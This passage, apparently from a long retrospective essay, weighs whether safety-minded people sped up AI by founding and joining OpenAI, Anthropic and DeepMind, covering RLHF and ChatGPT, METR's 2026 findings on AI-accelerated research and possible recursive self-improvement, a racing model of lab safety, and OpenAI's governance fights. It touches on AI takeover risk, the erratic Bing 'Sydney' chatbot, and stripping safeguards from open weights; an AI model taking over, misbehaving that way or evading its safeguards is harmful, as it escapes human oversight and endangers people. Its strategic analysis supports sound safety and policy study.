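Marks's positive case relies instead on a step-by-step plan in which each generation of AI is safe enough not to take over and useful enough to help people make the next one safe. If this has any chance of working, small improvements in today's models matter a lot, and he thinks past safety work produced some. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a takeover is, so the plan will seem to be working until it fails.

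Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each country had sensible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks replied that he was less like a general than an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps his army fight. Ngo liked the comparison but argued that once hundreds of such engineers are at work, nobody can tell those who are trying to prevent the war from those who have found a good excuse to build weapons.

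Marks also limits his defence. He thinks that speeding up a favourite developer is very unlikely to be the best thing a person can do, and would rather people joined independent research and testing groups or safety teams. To check that he isn't just helping Anthropic win, he asks whether he would want every developer to have his results. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and colleagues who care more about the commercial race would object to sharing it. Christiano and Marks both defend alignment research inside AI companies, but neither offers much defence of founding one.

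### If the worried people had stayed away

Another commenter under *What just happened?* defended the whole effort, arguing that "AI will be built by people who build AI", so those people had better be worried about extinction. If everyone with this worry had given up anything that might speed AI up fifteen years ago, the commenter argued, Google Brain, Facebook's AI researchers, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, more slowly and with less focus. By the time AI became dangerous, no head of a lab would have warned the public about it. Campaigners who went to see senators would have looked like complete outsiders, and the companies would have lobbied against them. Alignment researchers would have had extra years, but would have spent them afraid to work on real systems in case they made them more capable. Even if they had solved the problem in theory, the companies would have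 had little reason to listen.

Ngo advises people to choose as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, and he thinks anyone who did so would be much less likely to join a reckless company in the hope of limiting the harm. A third commenter noticed that the defence above uses the same principle and reaches the opposite answer, because if every worried person stays out, only people who aren't worried are left to build AI.

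This is a good argument for having some worried people inside whatever labs exist. It doesn't fully justify starting new labs, because the commenter grants that AI would have arrived more slowly without them. The defence works only if the extra time was worth less than the extra care. The commenter thinks it was, because theory done far from real systems seems unlikely to succeed, but people who believe in that research will value the lost years much more highly. The argument also assumes that the only alternative was to have no worried people in the labs. They could have joined Google in small numbers, for instance, or spent the same years warning senators, as a few did.

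Some people would defend the decisions without claiming that they lowered the risk. One commenter pointed out that many who worry about AGI also want it to cure cancer and end poverty, and accept a substantial risk because they see no other quick way to do either. Another said that some effective altruists care more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about the odds of survival. These are coherent reasons to build AI, but they aren't the ones the founders gave, and they make the question of consent harder. The founders could at least say that they were trying to protect people who had never agreed to the danger. Under this defence, somebody else decides that the benefits are worth risking those people's safety.

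### Counting good and bad effects the same way

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with RLHF researchers for years before ChatGPT came out. He remembers them saying that the work mattered because it might well not happen without them. Yet a common defence of the same work is that somebody else would soon have done it. People who say both are assuming that the good effects depended on them but the bad ones would have happened anyway.

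Discounting the harm, but not the good, for what would have happened anyway can make a harmful project look like a success. Suppose a project does three units of good and five of harm, and 80% of each would have happened anyway. The project is responsible for 0.6 units of good and 1 unit of harm, so it made things slightly worse. Someone who discounts only the harm counts three units of good against one of harm and concludes that the project was a great success. When the same share of the good and the harm would have happened anyway, discounting both changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad.

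Christiano replied that he had always thought someone else would probably do RLHF. He thought Schulman's team would have built something just as good for ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have listened to a strong argument against RLHF, so an RLHF team at a company with no ties to Christiano's circle would be better evidence. Christiano's position is at least consistent, since he also admitted he might have done better to wait.

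The harms and benefits of a decision shouldn't always be discounted equally for what would have happened anyway. If AI would arrive at about the same speed whoever builds it, a careful lab can fairly say that AI is coming regardless, while counting its own good conduct as a benefit that would otherwise be missing. Anthropic's bet follows this reasoning. RLHF is different because the same training makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell, so a rival who supplied one effect would have supplied the other.

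One commenter went further and argued that companies would have done the commercially useful safety work anyway, because they have to fix the faults that their customers notice. On this view, safety researchers who did that work early used up years they could have spent on problems companies ignore. Someone replied that early work may still help, because a fault can be bad enough for a company to fix but not bad enough to make the whole world stop until it is solved. They did accept a weaker version of the argument, that researchers who work on obvious problems make less difference than they tend to think, and added that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do more good at an outside or government evaluator.

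Marks offered a further reason to distrust defences like his own. The effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so he thinks reviews of past decisions lean towards action, especially action that brings power. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is an example. One commenter guesses that if the company had gone first, his grandmother would now be using Claude, and Anthropic would have much more influence over the public and politicians. The customers it lost are easier to see than any slowing of the race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year anyway. An investor or employee who reviews that decision could easily conclude that restraint is a mistake, even if the decision was right.

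### Advancing alignment and backing careful people

Defenders of Anthropic who say that the safety community succeeded may have either of two goals in mind, advancing alignment faster than capabilities or putting careful people in charge. In principle, people can check the first goal at each stage by asking whether they know more about controlling a system of a given ability than they otherwise would have. A group can fail at the first goal for years and still achieve the second if it ends up with power and uses it well.

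Tom, the commenter who thought alignment had plausibly lost ground to capabilities, says the founding of Anthropic now makes sense only as a bet on the second goal. He estimates that about 90% of its staff work on capabilities. If safety people had all refused such work, he thinks, most of these employees would be doing alignment research, and there could be many more independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems and study how to control them. In his view, Anthropic's future good deeds have to make up for that loss. He suspects the founders had something quite different in mind at the start.

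Anthropic's statements partly fit this view. In a 2023 essay, the company called it a key goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work, which is almost word for word the first goal. Its "calculated bet" is a version of the second. But Anthropic also wrote in that essay that a careful organisation must be able to build safety research into real systems quickly, so it wanted to be an important developer from early on.

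The person arguing with Tom made a similar point about the wider community. MIRI used to talk about "pivotal acts", drastic steps that the first group with very powerful AI might take to make the world safe, and that plan would have given the right people enormous power. The same person guessed that Anthropic's founders had always presented themselves as ethical people who should be "in the room" when it mattered, but agreed that the company had probably moved a long way from being in the room towards winning. Tom thought it would matter a lot if the community had said from the beginning that it meant to empower the good side. He called the shift in its emphasis over time an "amber flag".

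People can change goals for good reasons. If the founders came to believe that alignment depends mostly on ordinary care by whoever builds the system, they should worry more about who that is. But they would owe their supporters an explanation of what they had learned, since many people joined or funded the effort because of the first goal. The second goal also requires someone to judge who is careful. Ngo thinks the community has relied far too much on people saying "I care about x-risk" as evidence that the worry affects their decisions, and the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could all say that.

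## Did these projects speed up AI, and did openness help?

Putting careful people in charge is worth less if they also make the danger arrive much sooner. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without OpenAI, but much of what its researchers did is on record, and a few people have estimated how much sooner AI arrived because of OpenAI. The best-documented case is the alignment work on RLHF that led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Ngo calls that launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

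### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Christiano tells the early history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the method on feedback generated by a program. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human judgments would be more convincing, and the first project worked surprisingly well. Christiano then wanted to try language models. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led much of the work on GPT-1, helped him build a prototype, but the results weren't good enough to scale up. Irving joined around then and was even more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

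Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and its members refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of them, led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions. Meanwhile, Schulman's group was building WebGPT, the version that could browse the internet. A researcher who was on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". According to Ngo, ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT and additional techniques from InstructGPT.

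Christiano and his critics mostly agree about this chain, but disagree about how much RLHF mattered in it. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, training the model to imitate good example conversations. He credits the launch's success mainly to a free and simple chat window, and to the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

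Ngo answers that OpenAI's raters preferred an InstructGPT model trained with RLHF to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The first had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the second had 175 billion. This is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks, because the headline comparison was with plain GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, whereas Ngo describes the larger model as having already had supervised training. So the result shows that, to the raters at least, a little training on what people want can be worth a hundredfold increase in size, but not that human feedback is worth that much more than imitation. Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, also suspected that the small model had learned to please OpenAI's particular raters. Ngo at first said this didn't change his point much, then accepted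 that it might bring the figure "a long way down".

A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they had RLHF. OpenAI released two models that came close to this. It trained text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and it used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003, which came out just before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. One person who had tried the older model in small Turing tests found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two text-davinci models, including the data.

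Habryka also drew a comparison with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically enough in February 2023 to embarrass the company. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that supervised training had produced a product nobody could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLHF mattered more for avoiding bad answers than for producing good ones, and a large company needs to avoid bad answers before it can release a chatbot to the public.

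Habryka also recalls that, in arguments before ChatGPT, Christiano doubted that a lack of RLHF was holding back commercial use, since otherwise more people who cared only about capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka admits he may have the details wrong. If he has them right, Christiano's inference was mistaken, because the people who first made RLHF commercially successful were mostly colleagues of the safety researchers who had invented it. Christiano replied that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially.

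### How DeepMind turned to language models

DeepMind's leaders had expected AGI to come from something other than language models. Hassabis thought language had limited value without a connection to the real world, and the few people at DeepMind who took AGI seriously mostly believed it would need some kind of body. One team trained AI systems to control figures in simulated worlds. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, remembers a huge virtual world called Gaia, where the figures were meant to develop intelligence partly by hunting and eating each other. He says the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

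Irving changed this when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. *What just happened?* quotes an account by the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who says Irving knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them that they needed to do better. He also argued that language already contains the knowledge of people who live in the real world, so a model could learn a great deal from text alone. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis later said that he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and that you needed it "to build a real chatbot". Ngo thinks the work on Sparrow was important for Gemini, now Google's main family of models.

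A researcher worried about AI risk therefore brought the case for large language models from one leading lab to its main rival, then built that rival's first RLHF chatbot. At the same time, Anthropic, where many of the other RLHF pioneers had gone, was building the first Claude. This fits Ngo's point that the "someone else" in these arguments was often another safety-minded researcher.

Other groups could have made similar progress, however. Google researchers with no connection to AI safety had invented the transformer, the network design behind all these models, in 2017. Google also had a chatbot called LaMDA, and two of its developers left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT. DeepMind would have read about GPT-3 in 2020 even without hiring Irving, so he probably sped up its turn to language models by months rather than years.

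### A few weeks or a few years?

The most careful attempt to quantify these effects is an exchange between Christiano and Habryka from early 2023. Habryka first said that ChatGPT alone had probably advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this unreasonable because, if every event of that importance got so much credit, the effects would add up to far more than total actual investment.

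They were thinking of different totals. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside Google and Microsoft, and guessed that it came to between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept such an increase, and estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, which he described as not "enormously far away" from Christiano's.

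Most of the remaining gap comes from Habryka's view that investment prompted by ChatGPT would go much more directly to AGI than ordinary spending on AI, and so would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Habryka got the rest by also assuming that some of the extra investment would lead to more in later years, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made an enormous difference by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

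Christiano, by contrast, thought the public would have discovered how good language models were at about the same time even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That release came in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT's launch sped up AI by roughly fifteen weeks at most, even if it caused everything that followed. Christiano put the disagreement down to a lasting difference in outlook, since he tends to think technology follows from fundamentals such as cheaper computing, while Habryka gives more weight to particular people and events.

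The table sets these guesses beside two others, which cover much smaller and much larger parts of the story.

| Who estimated it | What they were estimating | How much sooner AI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2% to 5% rise in total AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
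| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's retrospective | Everything the AI safety community did | 24 to 48 months at most |

Christiano also guessed that he sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period. This is consistent with his estimate for himself, because 0.3% of three years is about three days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten, and said it would be wrong to dismiss the effect as unimportant.

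The first four figures can all be right without settling whether OpenAI as a whole made much difference. The argument that GPT-4 would have alerted everybody a few months later is a good defence of launching ChatGPT, but not of founding OpenAI, because OpenAI made GPT-4 too. Adding up the contributions of each part doesn't give the total. One reply to Christiano gave the example of two founders, neither of whom could have started their company alone. Each is responsible for the whole company in the sense that it wouldn't exist without that founder, so their separate contributions add up to twice its value.

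The decision to build larger language models probably mattered more than RLHF. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, and Ngo understands that Amodei partly wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei published the scaling-laws paper. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible, though he has withdrawn his claim that Amodei wouldn't hold the paper back. The commenter who gave 48 months as the upper limit thought unrelated organisations had been scaling their systems since 2012 and would eventually have reached the same point.

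Two to four years is an upper limit and a guess, but it is at least 25 times as long as Christiano thinks the ChatGPT release sped up AI. The premise that "our entry speeds things up little" is therefore easiest to defend for a single researcher joining an existing team and hardest for the people who founded OpenAI and those who chose to scale its models, since they created much of the opportunity that everyone else then said was already there.

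### Did an early start leave less to do later?

Some of those people accepted that they were speeding AI up, but relied on the overhang argument that progress would be slower later as a result. In 2023, Christiano said he would prefer the training run for a transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company spending $1 billion can quickly spend ten times more, he reasoned, while one already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending.

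So far spending has not reached a limit. Ngo cites a report that the capital expenditure of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. Early success seems to have attracted money faster than it used up the room for more spending. One commenter who had found the overhang argument extremely convincing now counts recent events as reasonable evidence against it. He thinks that if the excitement about language models had started four years later, the extra years of chip improvements wouldn't have made progress much faster.

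Progress has not slowed either. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their evidence included internal performance data on released and unreleased models, staffing figures and interviews with about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

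Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement, an index combining many tests into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear right answers, so Lorica doubts how far the result applies to messier work.

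METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI systems helping with research account for about 80% of the present speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

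Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software must improve for the pace of AI progress to double if computing power, the other source of progress, keeps growing at its old rate. Software must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the progress, and two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

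Software progress in turn needs both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much work, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

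On her reading, Anthropic had already passed a threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

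Defenders of the overhang argument never claimed that progress would slow down in absolute terms. Christiano had long expected AI to speed up AI research gradually, so a doubling is consistent with his view. But the doubling strengthens the objection that better software could cause a sudden jump even after developers had used up the spare hardware. METR found nothing that would obviously stop further acceleration in the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, less than a year away.

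An objection to METR's estimate gives some support to the more careful version of the argument, that even such a jump would be slower with fewer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. That fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share of the speed-up is below half. The model also implies that a shortage of chips would slow the research down even if AI systems did all the thinking.

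The same formula gives a rough estimate of how starting early changed the time available. If work had started four years later, as the commenter proposes, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years while spending stayed the same, researchers would have had four times the computing power when they reached any given level of AI. Four to the power 0.45 is about 1.9, so progress that takes twelve months in our world would have taken them a little over six. Starting early would therefore have added between five and six months near the dangerous level, but lost 48 months before it.

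That is a good trade only if one late month is worth more than about eight early ones. Christiano might say it is, because researchers in the late months have realistic systems to study. But the calculation assumes that an early start attracts no extra money for chips. If it attracts enough to quadruple the supply, the gain disappears, and spending on chips has risen sharply since 2023. Anyone who sped up AI to use up an overhang was therefore assuming that doing so wouldn't attract more money for chips, which was the assumption their own success was most likely to undermine.

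### What a race does to caution

OpenAI's founders also made a forecast about openness, hoping that sharing the technology widely would reduce the danger of one company controlling AGI. A mathematical model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had circulated by 2013, and published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice*, gives reasons to expect the opposite.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider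 a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able anyone is, including themselves. A team that takes slightly less care raises its chance of winning, and the size of the gain does not depend on how many rivals it has. But the team pays for its carelessness only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams, n, goes up. So each extra team makes recklessness cheaper for all of them. The choices are stable, in the sense that no team would want to change its own, when every team sets

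s = μ / (n × e)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose everyone knows every team's ability, and the best team leads the next by a margin d. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up will therefore give up the race only if the leader's safety is no more than d / e, so the leader chooses that level. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would cut its own safety enough to win.

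The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ and e are equal, for example when both are 0.5.

| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows anyone's ability | Risk if everyone knows everyone's ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Adding a second team raises the risk most, because a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners. Knowing more about the teams' abilities also raises the risk on average, because teams that know the race is close will take almost no care. But if each team knows only its own ability and cares little who wins, a third team can slightly lower the risk, because the best of three teams tends to be more able than the best of two and can take more care.

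Publishing research shows rivals how good you are and helps them catch up, which reduces the lead, d. If enmity, e, is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, its safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If openness halves the lead, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. OpenAI's founders could reply that losing to a lab that shares its work is less frightening. If sharing also halved e, the risk would return to 20%. Openness therefore helps in this model only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The founders' emails about DeepMind, which discuss bidding wars and getting "whipped", suggest that enmity did not fall much in the early years.

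The model has a single winner and doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a new team makes AI arrive sooner. It also assumes that all teams care equally about disaster, whereas each new lab believed it cared more than the last. But even founders who meant to be careful had to expect that their entry would alarm rivals, who would then put pressure on them to be less careful.

### How OpenAI became less open

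When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. About three weeks later, someone whose name OpenAI redacted from the published emails sent Musk Scott Alexander's essay against the plan. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the essay on 2 January 2016 in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman. Bostrom also soon warned that openness could make a race tighter.

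Sutskever conceded much of the point. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

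Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its leaders privately regarded openness as temporary and partly as a way to attract staff. They expected the later secrecy, so it is hard to call it a failed forecast. The public, and researchers who joined because of the promise of openness, had much less reason to expect it.

The first real test came in February 2019 with GPT-2. OpenAI said people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam, and at first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released two larger versions in May and August, watched for misuse, and published the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had made their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing power and put it online. The staged release had delayed outsiders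 by only about six months, but OpenAI had also shown that a lab could publish a model gradually and look for harm along the way.

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models. It sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. For a company in the lead, both reasons usually favor secrecy, so an outsider can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

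In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that the company was thinking of releasing a fairly strong language model that people could run on their own computers. One advantage he listed was that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Seven years earlier, the founders had presented openness as a way to keep any one company from dominating AI, but Altman was now recommending it partly to keep competitors out. He could have argued that fewer competitors would make the race safer, and the Armstrong model would support that, but the same argument would have counted against founding OpenAI.

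Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and they leaked to the public within days. A model's weights are the trained numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, more than five years later. By then, Chinese companies were already giving away strong models of their own.

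By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led an independent ranking of open-weight models on 3 December. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model harder to misuse. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

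Some Chinese companies are now becoming less open, as Sutskever recommended for OpenAI in 2016. In mid-November Alibaba launched a model that it says rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It kept the weights private, though it had published many of its earlier models.

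## Did they gain the influence they expected, and what did they do when forecasts failed?

Safety-minded founders and funders accepted some acceleration because they expected to gain influence. They thought careful people inside a leading lab could steer it, and that a careful lab could get its rivals to be more careful too. Open Philanthropy and Anthropic both wrote down much of what they hoped for, so their forecasts are easier to check than guesses about how fast AI would have advanced without these people.

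### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation made a bigger proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. Dewey (2017), its programme officer for AI risk, was hopeful for the same reason. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, he told an audience that the foundation wasn't just paying a group to do what it would have done anyway.

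The grant relied on the foundation's forecast that if AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution came within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That was a good forecast. The grant also relied on Karnofsky being able to change what OpenAI did. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious study of future policy problems and good basic research. After three years, the foundation would ask whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one.

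Years later, effective altruists were still asking in public what the seat had achieved. One answer was that Karnofsky had kept pressing the other leaders to think about safety and governance, and that it is hard to show what any single director changed. That is fair, but it is a small result for a grant whose whole case depended on influence.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI was getting more than it gave. He argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. By his count the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone who trusted the foundation would take it as a recommendation. Hoffman may have underestimated how much OpenAI needed the money, since Ngo's figures imply that the grant supplied more than a fifth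 of its donations. But that need ended in 2019, when Microsoft promised OpenAI $1 billion, a hundred times what Open Philanthropy paid each year. After that, Open Philanthropy could hardly threaten to withdraw its support.

The foundation was also close to the people it was supposed to watch. It disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said it had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs to get close to. Few people in 2017 knew enough to advise the foundation, but Karnofsky was getting much of his advice from people who had already decided that working at OpenAI was a good idea.

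### The Charter and the firing of Altman

Early in 2018 Musk left the board, and OpenAI listed Karnofsky among the remaining directors. That April OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, which said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

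Karnofsky may have helped to win this promise, which is the kind of thing Open Philanthropy wanted from the seat. But the promise seems unlikely ever to take effect. OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough to deserve its help, and most of the labs in this story were founded by people who doubted another lab's care. The trigger is also hard to reach in a close race, when the promise would be most useful. If three labs are level and there is a 90% chance that one of them will build AGI within two years, each has only a 30% chance of getting there first, so the promise would not apply. In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities because it thought that advocating safety from outside would not be enough.

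On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired Altman. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021. Besides Altman and Brockman, the directors were Sutskever, the entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman quit within hours. Microsoft announced that it had hired both men, but four days after the firing Altman was chief executive again, as Good Morning America reported. According to OODA Loop, more than 90% of the staff had threatened to leave, and most of the directors, including Toner, lost their seats.

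The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of their findings, the old board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also said that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. We have only OpenAI's summary, and it comes from the board that then endorsed Altman. The loss of trust also wasn't entirely separate from safety, since Altman had earlier tried to remove Toner after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

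If WilmerHale was right, the directors fired the chief executive because they didn't trust him, not to slow OpenAI down. They had the legal power to fire him but couldn't make it last. That is worse for the theory of the careful insider than a failed attempt to slow the company would have been. Directors who couldn't keep a chief executive out would have had at least as much trouble cancelling a profitable product on safety grounds, since the same staff and the same investor could have objected.

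Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's self-governance. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called for regulation. In the same month, Altman broke up the long-term safety team, then announced a new safety committee that he would help lead, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

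DeepMind's founders did not gain much more influence through a contract. Google agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought the lab, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long-running attempt to win more independence.

### What two attorneys general won

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that had controlled OpenAI would run charitable projects instead. OpenAI said it needed the new structure to raise enough capital for its mission. But because it had started as a charity, it had to deal with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who represent the people a charity is supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity.

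They objected and negotiated for most of a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

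The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), in which Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the restructuring plan, compared the result with what came before.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes, down to management | No | It appoints directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
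| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Kept with the rest of the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years |

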